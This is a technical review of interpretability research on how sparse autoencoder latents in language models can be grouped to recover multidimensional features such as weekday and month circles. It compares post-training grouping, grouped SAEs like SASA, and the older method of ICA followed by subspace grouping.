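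Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of the researchers work, summarizes the study in *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* In an example from the temperature manifold, a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end and a latent about extreme heat fires at the other.

Most SAEs represented years with latents for the last digit, which fire on every tenth year, and separate latents for the decade. The year 1987, for example, activates one latent for years ending in 7 and another for the 1980s. If the digit and the decade vary independently and lie in separate subspaces, the year is separable by the definition of Engels and colleagues, and putting the two kinds of latents in separate groups would be reasonable. But a researcher who wants to recover the whole helix would consider that grouping a failure. The year labels in the prompts don't determine which grouping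 is correct.

The design of the SAE also affects where each latent fires. Around the weekday circle, TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, while SAEs with the ordinary sparsity penalty divided it with straight boundaries. Individual latents matched poorly across SAEs, whether the team compared decoder vectors or activations on random text. But when they compared activations only on inputs from one manifold, the match between SAEs was strong. This is some of the best evidence in the study that the group is the right thing to look for, because it shows that different SAEs divide the same manifold in different ways.

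### Five similarity measures on nine latents

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures for grouping latents: the cosine similarity of decoder vectors, conditional co-activation probability, the Pearson correlation of activation strengths, PMI and Ising couplings. They took the top three latents for each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperature). A good measure would give high scores to pairs from the same manifold and low scores to pairs from different ones.

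Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the three manifolds most cleanly, while decoder cosine and Pearson correlation failed to separate them. The team concluded that manifold membership depends on when latents fire, not on the direction of their decoder vectors.

Pearson correlation may fail because latents tile the manifold. Where one latent takes over from another, the first weakens as the second strengthens, so their strengths can be poorly correlated even on tokens where both are active. Conditional co-activation ignores strength and counts only whether both fired.

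Nine latents make 36 pairs, nine of which are within a manifold. A random ordering would put those nine pairs ahead of all the others about once in 94 million tries, so a clean separation is very unlikely to be luck. But the test is too easy in the respects that matter most for the Ising model. Colours, days and temperatures are quite different topics, and every latent in the test came from one of the three manifolds. The test included no latent that fires on almost everything, and none for a separate concept that often appears alongside weekdays, such as the time of day.

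In those cases, conditional co-activation should go wrong and Ising couplings should do better. Without them, the two measures performed about equally well, so this comparison gives no reason to prefer Ising couplings, which take more compute. It also doesn't test negative couplings, because high conditional co-activation within each manifold means that its top latents fire together.

The team also compared three ways of plotting a manifold once its latents are known, using the top three latents for the days and for the colours. They plotted the latents' activations directly, rebuilt the activation vectors from those latents alone (as Engels and colleagues do), and projected the original activation vectors onto the subspace spanned by the three decoder vectors. The projection gave the most faithful picture. It doesn't depend on whether the three latents fire, so it can show parts of the manifold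 that other latents cover.

But the projection also keeps whatever other features contribute in that subspace. This interference matters little for prompts that differ mainly in the day, though it could matter a great deal on ordinary text, where rebuilding from the group's latents filters out most of it. The result also shows that decoder vectors are useful in the second half of the procedure, whether or not they are useful for forming groups.

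### A run without labels

For the search without prompt labels, the team used a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents and grouped the latents by their couplings. The SAE has an average of 64 active latents per token, but the number can vary between tokens, so it fits the Ising model's assumptions better than a strict TopK SAE does.

Temperature, colours and political bias, three of the nine labelled manifolds, each appeared as a separate community whose points formed a coherent shape. Finding political bias is more impressive than finding temperature, because the vocabulary of political opinion varies much more than that of weather reports.

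The team also found a manifold it had not been looking for, which encodes the degree of measurement error or imprecision in scientific writing. This is a plausible candidate for a multidimensional feature, and people searching for familiar shapes like rings of weekdays would probably have missed it. But the interpretation comes from looking at the community, and passages about measurement error share many words and a style, which could also explain why these latents were grouped. A stronger test would move Llama's activations along the manifold and check whether the model's statements become more or less certain, as Engels and colleagues did with weekdays and Mistral's answers.

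Four good communities show that the method can find manifolds in a real SAE, but they do not give a success rate. Estimating one would require checking a random sample of all the communities to see how many correspond to a single feature, and checking how many known features the method splits or misses.

Bhalla and colleagues describe recovery after training as possible but unreliable, because latents that respond to several things obscure the co-activation signal, and the groups can only be as good as the SAE's division of the manifold. They call the approach the best tool available but "a workaround, not a solution". Goodfire reports "clear success" with the search but doubts that processing SAE directions after training is the most efficient way to find manifolds. The company was already developing other designs, so it had an interest in that conclusion. The synthetic results still support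 it, because the blocks faded whenever the SAE had too few or too many active latents, and no grouping method can choose that number after training.

### Whether the verdict on decoder angles conflicts with the weekday circles

Decoder cosine failed on the days of the week in Llama, but clustering by decoder cosine found the weekday circles in GPT-2 and Mistral. Differences between the tests could explain most of this discrepancy.

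The nine latents were probably a biased sample for this purpose. If the team chose the top three for each manifold with the same search they used to measure capture, each choice removed the direction it explained before the next choice. On a circle, a latent at 0° leaves only the perpendicular direction to explain, so the next choice tends to be a latent near 90°, which has a cosine similarity of about 0 with the first. Because such a search tends to find latents with dissimilar decoder vectors, the low scores are weak evidence about the other weekday latents, which might lie at small angles to one of the three.

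The clusters in Engels and colleagues' work form through chains of neighbours, so they also do not need every pair of latents to be similar. The Llama comparison used only three latents per manifold and left out any others that could have linked them. It therefore tested whether decoder cosine can identify members of a group one pair at a time, which is a harder requirement than the weekday clusters had to meet.

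Bhalla and colleagues give two theoretical reasons to distrust decoder cosine. The first is that spanning latents can be orthogonal, but their own results on Llama show that its SAEs are not in the capture regime. The second is that latents covering neighbouring patches need not have similar decoder vectors, depending on how the SAE divides the manifold. If a single latent reconstructs each patch, its decoder vector must point towards that patch, so latents for small neighbouring patches must point in similar directions. If several latents jointly reconstruct each patch, as in dilution, each can supply a different part of the reconstruction, and their directions are much less constrained.

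The weekday circles show that decoder vectors can carry useful information about groups, which rules out the strongest reading of the Llama result. That result is still a good reason not to rely on decoder vectors alone. Calendar features are common in text and have a simple shape, so colours and temperature may be more typical. A direct comparison would run both procedures on the same SAE, keep all the weekday latents in the data and see which of them each procedure puts in the weekday group.

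## Learning the groups during training instead

The methods described so far all group the latents of a flat SAE, whose training does not encourage latents to form groups. An alternative is to train an SAE whose latents belong to groups from the start. At least three teams have tried this, with results ranging from discouraging to strong. None of them has shown that trained groups beat a good grouping of a flat SAE's latents.

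### Pairs of latents that share a penalty

Josh Engels, the first author of the weekday circle study, worked on this with Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann in the summer of 2024. He described the work about a year later in *Negative Results on Group SAEs*. The team wanted an SAE that finds multidimensional features directly, without a clustering step. They borrowed a penalty from earlier research on image data, which divides the latents into equal groups $g$ before training and replaces the sum of activations with

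$$\lambda \sum_g \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} f_i^2}$$

The penalty for two latents that each have an activation of 1 is 1.41 if they share a group and 2 if they don't. The loss is therefore lower when latents that fire together are in the same group.

The first tests used synthetic data, with 1,600 circles (strictly, ellipses) at random orientations in 200 dimensions. Each circle was present in 1% of the data points, so a point was the sum of 16 circles on average. For comparison, the team trained two flat SAEs with 12,800 and 25,600 latents. Both found the planes of the circles but recovered only about half of the variance. The larger one used about twice as many latents per circle. A good grouped SAE would avoid this splitting and use only four latents per circle, which Engels takes to be the minimum.

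The team then trained SAEs with groups of two. The latents in each pair lay in the plane of the same circle but pointed in the same direction, because duplicating a latent lowers the penalty. One latent with an activation of 1 has a penalty of 1, while two identical latents with activations of 0.5 rebuild the same vector with a penalty of 0.71. An extra penalty on positive dot products within a pair made the two latents perpendicular. But the SAE still learned several pairs for each plane, and the team never solved that problem.

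Some of this duplication was unavoidable, because two latents with non-negative activations cannot cover a whole circle. Fel and colleagues found evidence that this restriction matters when they tested SMixAE, another design with multidimensional units, on sums of synthetic manifolds. They allowed negative activations and kept only the groups with the largest norms, which together raised the average $R^2$ per manifold from 0.71 to 0.85. The result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the negative activations.

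### The same method on GPT-2

Engels's team next trained grouped SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, where the original clustering had found its circles. At the same sparsity, the grouped SAE explained slightly more variance than a flat SAE with the ordinary penalty. The two latents in a group often fired on the same tokens. Some groups looked somewhat interpretable, but the team saw little interesting multidimensional structure in them, and Engels thought clustering a normal SAE might well have found the same examples. Grouped versions with a gate or TopK did not show the same improvement, and TopK worked especially badly.

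The team also checked a feature they already knew, the months of the year. They collected sentences ending in a month, took the 25 latents that fired most on them, and rebuilt the activations from those latents alone. The months formed a circle with both the grouped and the flat SAE. The flat latents mostly fired on single months, while many of the grouped latents fired on several neighbouring months, which may mean the groups were learning more of the circle's plane.

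About half of the 25 grouped latents shared a group with another latent in the list. This is far more than chance would produce, but the 25 latents still came from about 19 different groups, so recovering the whole circle would have required combining those groups.

### Why fixed groups were a problem

The post gives three reasons why groups of a fixed size may not work:

- Some features have more than two dimensions, and most features may need no group at all.
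- A latent may belong to several features, but fixed groups give it only one place.
- If two latents belong together but start in different groups, the loss gives them no incentive to move towards the same group.

To test the third reason, Engels trained an SAE on synthetic data, shuffled the learned vectors among the groups and continued training. The SAE could not rearrange them into the correct groups.

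The team also considered several ways to learn the groups during training. The simplest, which they never tried, was to regularly reassign latents according to how often they fire together, in effect repeating the post-training grouping throughout training. In a small experiment without an SAE, Engels gave each of 100 items a position in a plane and trained the positions so that items from the same pair moved closer together and other items moved apart. This worked when only one pair appeared at a time. When pairs also appeared together by chance, the correct pairs still formed, but the layout as a whole bent into a ring. The training method produced the ring, so a circle in a learned layout may not reflect structure in the data.

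Engels also doubts that success is easy to measure. A group of latents with related meanings could be a multidimensional feature or several correlated one-dimensional features, and researchers know the right answer for only a few cases, such as the calendar circles. He adds that clustering is a strong baseline and might be hard to beat. He concludes that there may be a good idea in this area, but he would recommend working on it only to someone who already has an intuition for where to look.

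### The case for an exponential number of latents

In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) argue that flat SAEs have to split multidimensional features, and they propose a grouped design called SASA that avoids this splitting.

The first part of their argument is about geometry. Suppose that a feature's points lie at distance $t$ from zero in a subspace of $d$ dimensions and cover at least a patch of the sphere of that radius. Suppose also that the SAE may use at most $k$ latents for any one point, with $k$ smaller than $d$. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$ everywhere, the number of latents must then satisfy

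$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. With one latent per point, the exponent is $d-1$. For an error of 10%, a circle needs 16 directions, a sphere in three dimensions at least 200, and a sphere in four dimensions more than 2,300, even if activations can be negative. If $k$ is at least $d$, however, $d$ directions are enough. The exponential growth therefore depends on very few latents firing for each feature.

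The second part addresses why training would lead to such a solution. In the circle case already described, extra latents lower the sum of activations even though a few could rebuild every point. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the same holds in any number of dimensions, and argue that the process continues until every point has a latent close to its direction. They present this as the reason for the dilution that Bhalla and colleagues saw in Llama.

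The proof shows that extra latents help, but not that they help enough to be worth taking from other features. It also assumes a single feature at a fixed distance from zero, and the SAEs that Michaud and colleagues trained stopped tiling once that distance varied. Finally, the proof applies to a penalty on the sum of activations, which TopK SAEs don't use.

In a synthetic test by Dalili and Mahdavi themselves, TopK SAEs split features much less than the word "exponential" suggests. The researchers generated 256 features with up to 16 dimensions and added four of them together in each data point. An SAE with 64 active latents used 8.1 latents for a four-dimensional feature and 31.8 for a 16-dimensional one, or about two per dimension. The number jumped to 647 only for 16-dimensional features in an SAE with 32 active latents, which were too few to describe them. That SAE still used only 8.0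 latents for a four-dimensional feature.

### How SASA defines and trains its groups

SASA divides its latents into $K$ groups of width $r$. The encoder computes $r$ numbers, positive or negative, for each group, and the SAE keeps the $s$ groups with the largest norm. Each active group contributes a point in its own subspace of up to $r$ dimensions. The choice of groups depends only on the norm, so using several directions within a group carries no penalty, and tiling the feature has no advantage.

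The loss adds a second term to the reconstruction error:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_{\dim} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert D_k E_k \rVert_*$$

$E_k$ and $D_k$ are the encoder and decoder matrices of group $k$. The nuclear norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its main directions. Penalizing it tends to shrink the directions a group doesn't need. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for one isolated feature spread evenly over a sphere, the loss is lowest when a single group represents the whole feature, if that group is wide enough and the penalty is not too strong.

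The penalty only partly matches a group's rank to the dimension of its feature. In a test with groups of width 10, it lowered the effective rank of groups for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, where the ideal is 1. For eight-dimensional features, the rank barely changed, from 8.1 to 7.9. So the rank of a SASA group is a poor estimate of a simple feature's dimension.

### Results against flat SAEs

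The main GPT-2 comparison used layer 7, with 24,576 decoder vectors and 300 million training tokens for every design. SASA divided these vectors into 4,096 groups of six. The table shows the results with 120 active latents per token (20 groups for SASA). Each flat figure is the best result among TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. Matryoshka trains nested subsets of latents to reconstruct the activations on their own.

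| Measure | Best flat SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absorption, first letters (lower is better) | 21.7% | 11.3% |
| Mean absorption, concept families (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Predicting the family member, up to 6 decoder vectors | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Predicting the family member, up to 24 decoder vectors | 86.7% | 94.8% |

Absorption happens when a latent for a general property, such as "starts with S", does not activate on some words with that property because a more specific latent activates in its place. The researchers also tested whether the same units responded to a whole family of related concepts, using ten families of 4 to 16 terms. In the prediction test, the task was to identify which member of the family was present.

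SASA did worse in some comparisons. With 60 active latents, BatchTopK had lower first-letter absorption, 9.1% against 10.7%. SASA also reconstructed the activations less accurately. Among SAEs half as wide, with 120 active latents, it preserved 98.5% of GPT-2's predictive performance, while the flat SAEs preserved at least 99.5%.

The concept-family tests also treat a whole SASA group as one unit but each flat latent as a separate unit. A group with six directions has more ways to respond to a family than a single latent, so some of the difference in absorption comes from the units compared. The prediction test also counts only units that fire on at least half of a family's examples, which would exclude a latent that fires only on Monday from the weekday family. When a flat SAE tiles a feature, such latents are the ones that distinguish its members. A grouping method that collected them could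 improve the flat SAE's results considerably.

### The months in Mistral 7B

Dalili and Mahdavi also compared how the two kinds of SAE represent the months in Mistral 7B. They selected every latent in the flat SAE and every group in SASA that fired on at least 20% of the occurrences of some month name and on fewer than 1% of background tokens. This gave 77 latents and 8 groups. They then identified which active latent or group contributed most in each direction around the ring of months. Twelve latents contributed most in some part of the ring, compared with two groups.

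Eight groups are easier to read one at a time than 77 latents, but the counts exaggerate the difference. The groups contain 64 decoder vectors in total, which is close to 77. The rule also tends to admit more latents than groups because many more latents fire. The published Mistral SAE averages 285 active latents per token, compared with 10 active groups for SASA.

More importantly, the researchers counted the 77 latents separately. Engels and colleagues had already found a month circle at the same layer of Mistral by clustering decoder vectors, so grouping could have reduced the 77 latents to far fewer units. SASA did not put the months in one group, so its users would also have to do some grouping.

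Training groups can also cause the opposite problem, merging separate features. Group 1473 of the GPT-2 SASA responds to weekdays, months, seasons and years, which the original clustering had separated in the same layer. A token that names a day does not usually name a month, so by the definition of Engels and colleagues this group probably contains a mixture of features. Choosing groups by their norm does not prevent this, because two features that never occur together can share a six-dimensional group without activating any extra groups. The month circle that Dalili and Mahdavi show inside the group comes from a projection they fitted to the calendar order, so it is weaker evidence than a circle that appears without labels.

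Their interventions on Mistral give better evidence that the model uses the groups. In prompts that repeat a sentence containing a month, they removed the subspace of the best month group at the month's first mention. The probability that the model completed the repetition with any month fell from 86.1% to 40.9%, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Because the experiment measured the total probability of all month names, it shows that the group carries the information that a month is present. Finding out whether the position inside the group determines which month the model names would require a test like the one on the weekday circle.

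### A third design, and the question of width

Fel and colleagues trained three kinds of grouped SAE on vision models and reached similar conclusions. On synthetic sums of manifolds, single groups recovered 93–97% of a manifold's variance, while a flat TopK SAE recovered about 53%. But this comparison matched each manifold to one group in the grouped SAEs and to one latent in the flat SAE. A single latent with non-negative activations can explain at most a quarter of a circle's variance, so the flat SAE could not have done well on the curved shapes unless its latents were grouped first.

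Their results are more useful for choosing group width. When they allowed groups up to 16 dimensions on DINOv3, a vision model, the average group used only about three. This suggests that it may be safe to set a generous width, since training can leave the extra dimensions unused. But this is an average over groups in an image model, and in the SASA test above, groups used several dimensions for features that had one.

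Wider groups in SASA also mean that fewer groups can be active at once, because the total number of active latents is fixed. With 30 active latents in GPT-2, five groups of six can be active, or 15 groups of two. The narrower groups cut first-letter absorption from 14.9% to 7.7% but raised concept-family absorption from 7.9% to 19.3%. No single width was best for both, which is the problem Engels anticipated with groups of a fixed size.

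### What a fair comparison would need

Grouping after training avoids having to choose a group width, since groups can have any size. A researcher can also rerun the procedure on any published SAE with another threshold or similarity measure in an afternoon. Learning the groups during training requires a new SAE for every layer and group width. By Dalili and Mahdavi's figures, collecting Mistral's activations takes about 197 seconds per million tokens, so the 500 million tokens they used would take about 27 hours before any training. Their SASA needed half as many tokens as the published flat SAE, but that saving only matters if the flat SAE does not already exist.

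Grouping after training is limited by how the flat SAE split the features. If one latent represents two features, or no latent represents part of a feature, regrouping the latents can't fix it. Learning the groups during training can change the latents themselves, which is the strongest reason to expect it to do better.

Neither study tests whether it does. Engels's team rebuilt the months from the 25 best latents of each SAE, and both reconstructions formed a circle. But they chose the latents using month labels, so this did not test a grouping procedure. Dalili and Mahdavi clustered the decoder vectors of the published GPT-2 and Mistral SAEs, much as Engels and colleagues had done, but only to measure redundancy. The median cluster had 2.18 times as many latents as the dimensions needed to explain 80% of its variance in GPT-2, and 1.67 times as many in Mistral. They did not apply the absorption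 or prediction tests to these clusters.

To compare grouping latents after training with learning the groups during training, researchers should use a flat SAE and a grouped SAE trained on the same layer and text, with similar reconstruction quality. They should group the flat SAE's latents with the best available methods, since decoder angles alone may miss latents that fire together. They should choose thresholds on some features and evaluate on others. Each group should count as one unit in both SAEs, with the same total number of decoder vectors available for prediction. The researchers should also record how many unrelated features each group contains, because a method can reduce absorption simply by making its groups larger.

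## How closely the procedures follow ICA followed by grouping

In the late 1990s, signal-processing researchers could use ICA to separate mixed signals into one-dimensional sources, but some real sources needed several dimensions. A common solution was to run ICA anyway and then sort its outputs into groups. Grouping the latents of an SAE after training follows the same plan. There is a theorem about when the ICA method works, so it matters how similar the two procedures are.

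### Sources with several dimensions

ICA assumes that the observations $x$ are linear mixtures of hidden sources, $x = As$. For example, several microphones at a party each record a weighted sum of all the voices. ICA looks for a matrix $W$ that makes the entries of $s = Wx$ as independent as possible. If the voices are independent and not normally distributed, this recovers them, apart from their order, sign and scale.

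The ICA model treats every source as a single number. Cardoso (1998), in *Multidimensional independent component analysis*, started from the fact that ICA cannot determine a source's sign or scale, only the line it lies along. Since that line is a one-dimensional subspace, a natural step is to let a source have a subspace with more dimensions. He illustrated this with an electrocardiogram of a pregnant woman, in which the mother's heartbeat took up two dimensions and the fetus's took up one.

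Researchers now usually call this model independent subspace analysis (ISA):

$$x = A\,\big[s^1;\, s^2;\, \dots;\, s^M\big], \qquad I(s^1, \dots, s^M) = 0$$

Each source $s^m$ is now a vector, and $I$ is the mutual information between the sources. The entries within one source may depend on each other, but different sources must be independent. In the party example, each source is now a conversation whose speakers respond to each other, and separate conversations are independent.

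ISA can recover the subspace of a source but not a particular set of axes inside it, because rotating the axes leaves the independence between sources unchanged. If a source is a circle, every pair of perpendicular axes in its plane is equally good. Flat SAEs have the same ambiguity, since two training runs can produce different latents for the same circle.

Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000), in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, applied the idea to photographs. They looked for subspaces where the norms (lengths) of an image's projections were as independent of one another as possible. Their shorter account, *Emergence of Topography and Complex Cell Properties from Natural Images*, describes a run on 16 by 16 pixel patches of wildlife scenes. They reduced the data to 160 dimensions and divided that space into 40 subspaces of four dimensions each.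 The four filters in a subspace responded to edges of similar orientation and width in nearly the same place, but differed in phase (the exact alignment of light and dark bands). The norm therefore measured the strength of the edge, and the position inside the subspace encoded its phase. This is a multidimensional feature with a strength and a position, much like the weekday cones in GPT-2.

Their model gives each group of coordinates a log-probability of $-\alpha\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}$ plus a constant. Engels and his collaborators used a penalty of the same form for their grouped SAEs in 2024. Training an SAE with built-in groups is therefore close to ISA with fixed group sizes, while grouping latents after training is closer to ICA followed by grouping.

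### Unmixing first and grouping second

The two-step recipe rests on a way of splitting the ISA objective. Before unmixing, researchers usually whiten the data, which means rotating and rescaling it so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. After that, $W$ only has to be an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection). ISA then minimises the mutual information between the estimated sources $y^1, \dots, y^M$, which equals

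$$I(y^1, \dots, y^M) = I(\text{all coordinates}) - \sum_{m=1}^{M} I(\text{coordinates of } y^m)$$

The first term on the right is the ICA objective. The sum measures the dependence inside the groups, which should be large in ISA. A possible shortcut is to minimise the first term with ordinary ICA, then group the resulting coordinates, without changing them, to make the sum as large as possible.

In general, minimising one term and then improving the other does not minimise the whole expression. Cardoso suspected from numerical experiments that it often would here. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, proved it for some kinds of sources. Their result is

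$$W_{\mathrm{ISA}} = P\, W_{\mathrm{ICA}}$$

where $P$ is a permutation matrix, which only reorders the coordinates. The theorem holds if the sources meet an inequality on the entropy of their projections, which is true, for example, of sources with the same distribution in every direction and of two-dimensional sources that look the same after a quarter turn. Since a uniform circle looks the same after any rotation, it qualifies.

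The theorem guarantees that a good grouping exists but doesn't identify it. There are about 6 quadrillion ways to sort 30 coordinates into 15 pairs, so researchers need a faster search than trying them all. In *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution*, Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz swap two coordinates from different groups whenever this lowers the objective. They report that this greedy search is often enough, but that it is easy to construct cases where it fails.

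The closest earlier procedure to grouping SAE latents is in *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information*, by Póczos, Szabó and colleagues. They run ICA, estimate the mutual information between every pair of components, use these estimates as edge weights in a graph, and cluster the graph with Ncut, a spectral clustering method. The clusters can differ in size, and their sizes don't have to be specified in advance. In a simulation, they used this procedure to estimate ten hidden sources of two to five dimensions from 60 mixed signals. On 4,800 computer-generated faces, they asked for four groups and got components that corresponded mostly to the mouth, the eyebrows, the eyes and the outline of the face.

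It is an open question how far the shortcut works beyond the proven cases. Szabó and his co-authors tested it successfully on sources shaped like letters and cartoon faces, without knowing whether these met their condition. They also cite earlier studies in which ICA followed by a search for the best permutation did as well as general ISA algorithms, and sometimes better.

Bach and Jordan reached a less favourable conclusion. Bach and Jordan (2003), in *Beyond Independent Components*, drop the separate grouping step and look for the unmixing matrix and the links between components together. The links form a tree, or several disconnected trees, and each disconnected tree is one cluster. For an unmixing matrix $W$ and a set of links $T$, they minimise

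$$J(W, T) = I(s_1, \dots, s_m) - \sum_{(u,v) \in T} I(s_u, s_v)$$

together with a term that controls the number of links. This has the same structure as the split ISA objective, with the dependence inside each group approximated by the links of its tree.

In *Analyse en Composantes Indépendantes et Réseaux Bayésiens*, Bach and Jordan compared the joint method with two ICA algorithms, JADE and FastICA, in simulations with known clusters. Their error score is 0 for perfect unmixing and ignores differences that ISA cannot resolve, such as rotations inside a cluster. With four components, the ICA algorithms scored 0.60 and 0.65, and versions of the joint method scored between 0.14 and 0.25. With eight components, the ICA algorithms scored about 2.4, and versions of the joint method scored 0.9 to 1.1. Reordering ICA's components could not have removed this error, because the components themselves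 mixed different clusters. ICA can therefore make mistakes that grouping can't repair, even on the kind of data the recipe was designed for.

### Two circles that never appear together

A small example with four coordinates shows what the grouping step has to work with. On half of the inputs, the point lies on a circle of radius 1 in the plane of coordinates 1 and 2, and the other two coordinates are zero. On the other half, it lies on a circle in the plane of coordinates 3 and 4, and the first two are zero. Engels and colleagues used the same arrangement for the synthetic test in which clustering an SAE's decoder vectors recovered both planes.

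Suppose ICA has returned these four coordinates, two per plane, and we want to pair them up. Ordinary correlation doesn't help because it is zero for every pair. Within a plane, the product of the two coordinates is positive as often as negative, and across planes the product is always zero.

Hyvärinen and Hoyer compare the squares of the coordinates, which they call energies. If a source is usually absent, its coordinates tend to be non-zero at the same time, so their energies rise together even though their signs are unrelated.

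Now let each plane be active with probability $q$, where $q$ is at most 0.5 because the planes never overlap. For a point spread evenly around the circle, the average of $x_1^2$ is $q/2$, the average of $x_1^4$ is $3q/8$, and the average of $x_1^2 x_2^2$ is $q/8$. The correlation between the energies of two coordinates in the same plane is therefore

$$\frac{q/8 - q^2/4}{3q/8 - q^2/4} = \frac{1-2q}{3-2q}$$

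For two coordinates in different planes, the average product is zero, so the correlation is

$$\frac{-q^2/4}{3q/8 - q^2/4} = \frac{-2q}{3-2q}$$

| Probability $q$ that a plane is active | Same plane | Different planes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | −0.01 |

At $q = 0.5$, the energies (squares) of two coordinates in the same plane are uncorrelated, even though each determines the other, because two effects cancel. Both energies are zero whenever the plane is inactive, which raises the correlation. When the plane is active, the energies add up to 1, so one is small when the other is large, which lowers the correlation.

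The result depends on the grouping rule. If we link only coordinates with positively correlated energies, we get four groups of one coordinate each. If we ask for two clusters and allow negative values, we get the right pairs, because the same-plane correlation of 0 is higher than the cross-plane correlation of −0.5. If we use absolute values, the strongest links run between the planes, so the natural pairs wrongly combine one coordinate from each circle. Below $q = 0.25$, the same-plane correlation is larger even in absolute value, and at $q = 0.01$ all three rules give the right answer, as long as we ignore values as small as 0.01.

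Energy correlation is more useful on real data than you would expect from the first row of the table, for two reasons. Most features of a language model are rare, which puts them near the bottom of the table. Their strength also varies, which raises the same-plane correlation even when they are common. If the distance from the centre is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 2, the correlation at $q = 0.5$ rises from 0 to 0.12.

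Mutual information would pair the coordinates correctly on the same data, even at $q = 0.5$. Knowing one coordinate tells us only whether the other plane is active, which is 1 bit, but it also tells us the size of its partner in the same plane, which is far more information. If we record only whether each coordinate is zero, the phi coefficient is 1 within a plane and −1 across planes. These signed values separate the planes perfectly, but if we take absolute values, as Bhalla and colleagues do with their Ising couplings, all six pairs look equally strong and the four coordinates form a single group.

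#### The planes are not independent

ISA would also put all four coordinates in one group. When the first plane is active, the second is not, so the mutual information between the planes is 1 bit, but ISA requires it to be zero. No other choice of axes removes this dependence. Under ISA's strict definition, two circles that never appear together are therefore one four-dimensional source, and the single group is correct.

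Engels and colleagues would count two features instead, because their definition also splits a source that is a mixture. Their definition differs from ISA mainly in this condition, which is necessary for language because a word that names a weekday rarely names a colour as well.

For rare features, the violation of independence is tiny. At $q = 0.01$, the mutual information between two planes that are never active together is about 0.00015 bits, which would hardly affect a method that assumes independence. The violation becomes a problem for features that are common, or that exclude each other within a narrow context, where each is present much of the time.

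#### ICA may not return these axes

So far we have assumed that ICA finds two axes in each plane, but this can depend on the version of ICA. Many versions look for directions in which the data are as far as possible from a normal distribution. Some measure this by kurtosis, which for data with mean zero is the average fourth power divided by the squared variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

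At $q = 0.5$, the kurtosis along an axis inside one of the planes is also exactly 3, the same as for a normal distribution. Along a diagonal halfway between the two planes, such as $(x_1 + x_3)/\sqrt{2}$, it is 1.5. Kurtosis-based ICA would therefore return diagonals, and each of its components would mix the two circles. Entropy-minimising ICA would return axes inside the planes, because the data are exactly zero along those axes half of the time.

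At $q = 0.01$, the kurtosis is 150 inside a plane and 75 on the diagonal, so both versions agree. Kurtosis is a fourth-order statistic, and JADE relies on statistics of this order, which may partly explain why it did badly in Bach and Jordan's simulations.

### The two recipes step by step

The table sets the older recipe beside the procedures for SAEs.

| Step | ICA followed by grouping | Grouping the latents of an SAE |
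|---|---|---|
| Unmixing | Linear and invertible, with at most one component per dimension and values of either sign | Nonlinear, with many more latents than dimensions and no negative values |
| Objective | Independent components | Accurate reconstruction from few active latents |
| Units per feature | As many as the feature has dimensions | Often many more |
| Evidence for grouping | Mutual information, correlated energies | Decoder angles, co-activation, Ising couplings |
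| Recovering the feature | Read off the group's components | Add up decoder vectors, then apply PCA |

#### Unmixing

Activation vectors in GPT-2 small have 768 entries, so ICA could return at most 768 components. The SAE that Engels and colleagues clustered has 24,576 latents, many more than 768, to account for superposition. Even 1,000 two-dimensional features would need 2,000 components, so ICA would have to blend some of them.

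Engels and colleagues propose a multidimensional version of the superposition hypothesis, which they say assumes independence between features. Apart from the number of features, this is very close to the independent subspace analysis (ISA) model. The unmixing step has to change, because no matrix can invert a mixture with more source dimensions than observed dimensions. Szabó and colleagues call such cases overcomplete. They study a broader problem that includes echoes, and note that its overcomplete version has no known general solution.

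#### Independence and sparsity

ICA and SAE training have similar objectives. Hyvärinen and Hoyer treat ICA and sparse coding as the same decomposition when the data are images and the components form an invertible system. We can see why by assuming that each component follows a two-sided exponential distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. Fitting ICA to whitened data then means minimising $\sum_i |s_i|$, the same sum that the standard SAE penalty reduces.

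The results differ because an SAE can lower this sum by adding latents, which leads it to tile a circle, whereas ICA has a fixed number of components.

#### Spanning and tiling

ICA components therefore always span the subspace of a feature. A circular source gets two components, both are active at nearly every point, and the size of the group equals the dimension of the feature. The size of a group of latents is a much weaker guide to dimension, because ten latents could finely tile one circle or represent a feature with nearly ten dimensions.

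Exclusion between two latents that tile the week therefore suggests that they belong to one feature, but in the two-circle example it means that the two coordinates belong to different features. A pairwise measure gives the same result in both cases.

ISA doesn't face this conflict because it assumes that different sources are independent, so any dependence, positive or negative, must come from within a source. Using absolute Ising couplings follows the same logic, which is sound if features are independent, but features of language often are not. Features that exclude each other also produce negative couplings, unless other latents in the model account for the exclusion.

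#### Measures of dependence

Clustering by decoder angle has no counterpart in ICA followed by grouping, because all ICA axes are perpendicular after whitening and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0. Hyvärinen and Hoyer mention that energies have the advantage of being able to define which components are neighbours even when the vectors are all perpendicular and equally far apart. Angles between decoder vectors can be informative only because an SAE has more latents than dimensions and tiles the same subspace with several of them.

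Co-activation is closer to the older measures, because whether a latent fires is a coarse version of its energy. Firing is easy to record in an SAE, where latents are exactly zero on most inputs. The outputs of a linear unmixing matrix are almost never exactly zero, since noise and other sources leave small values everywhere.

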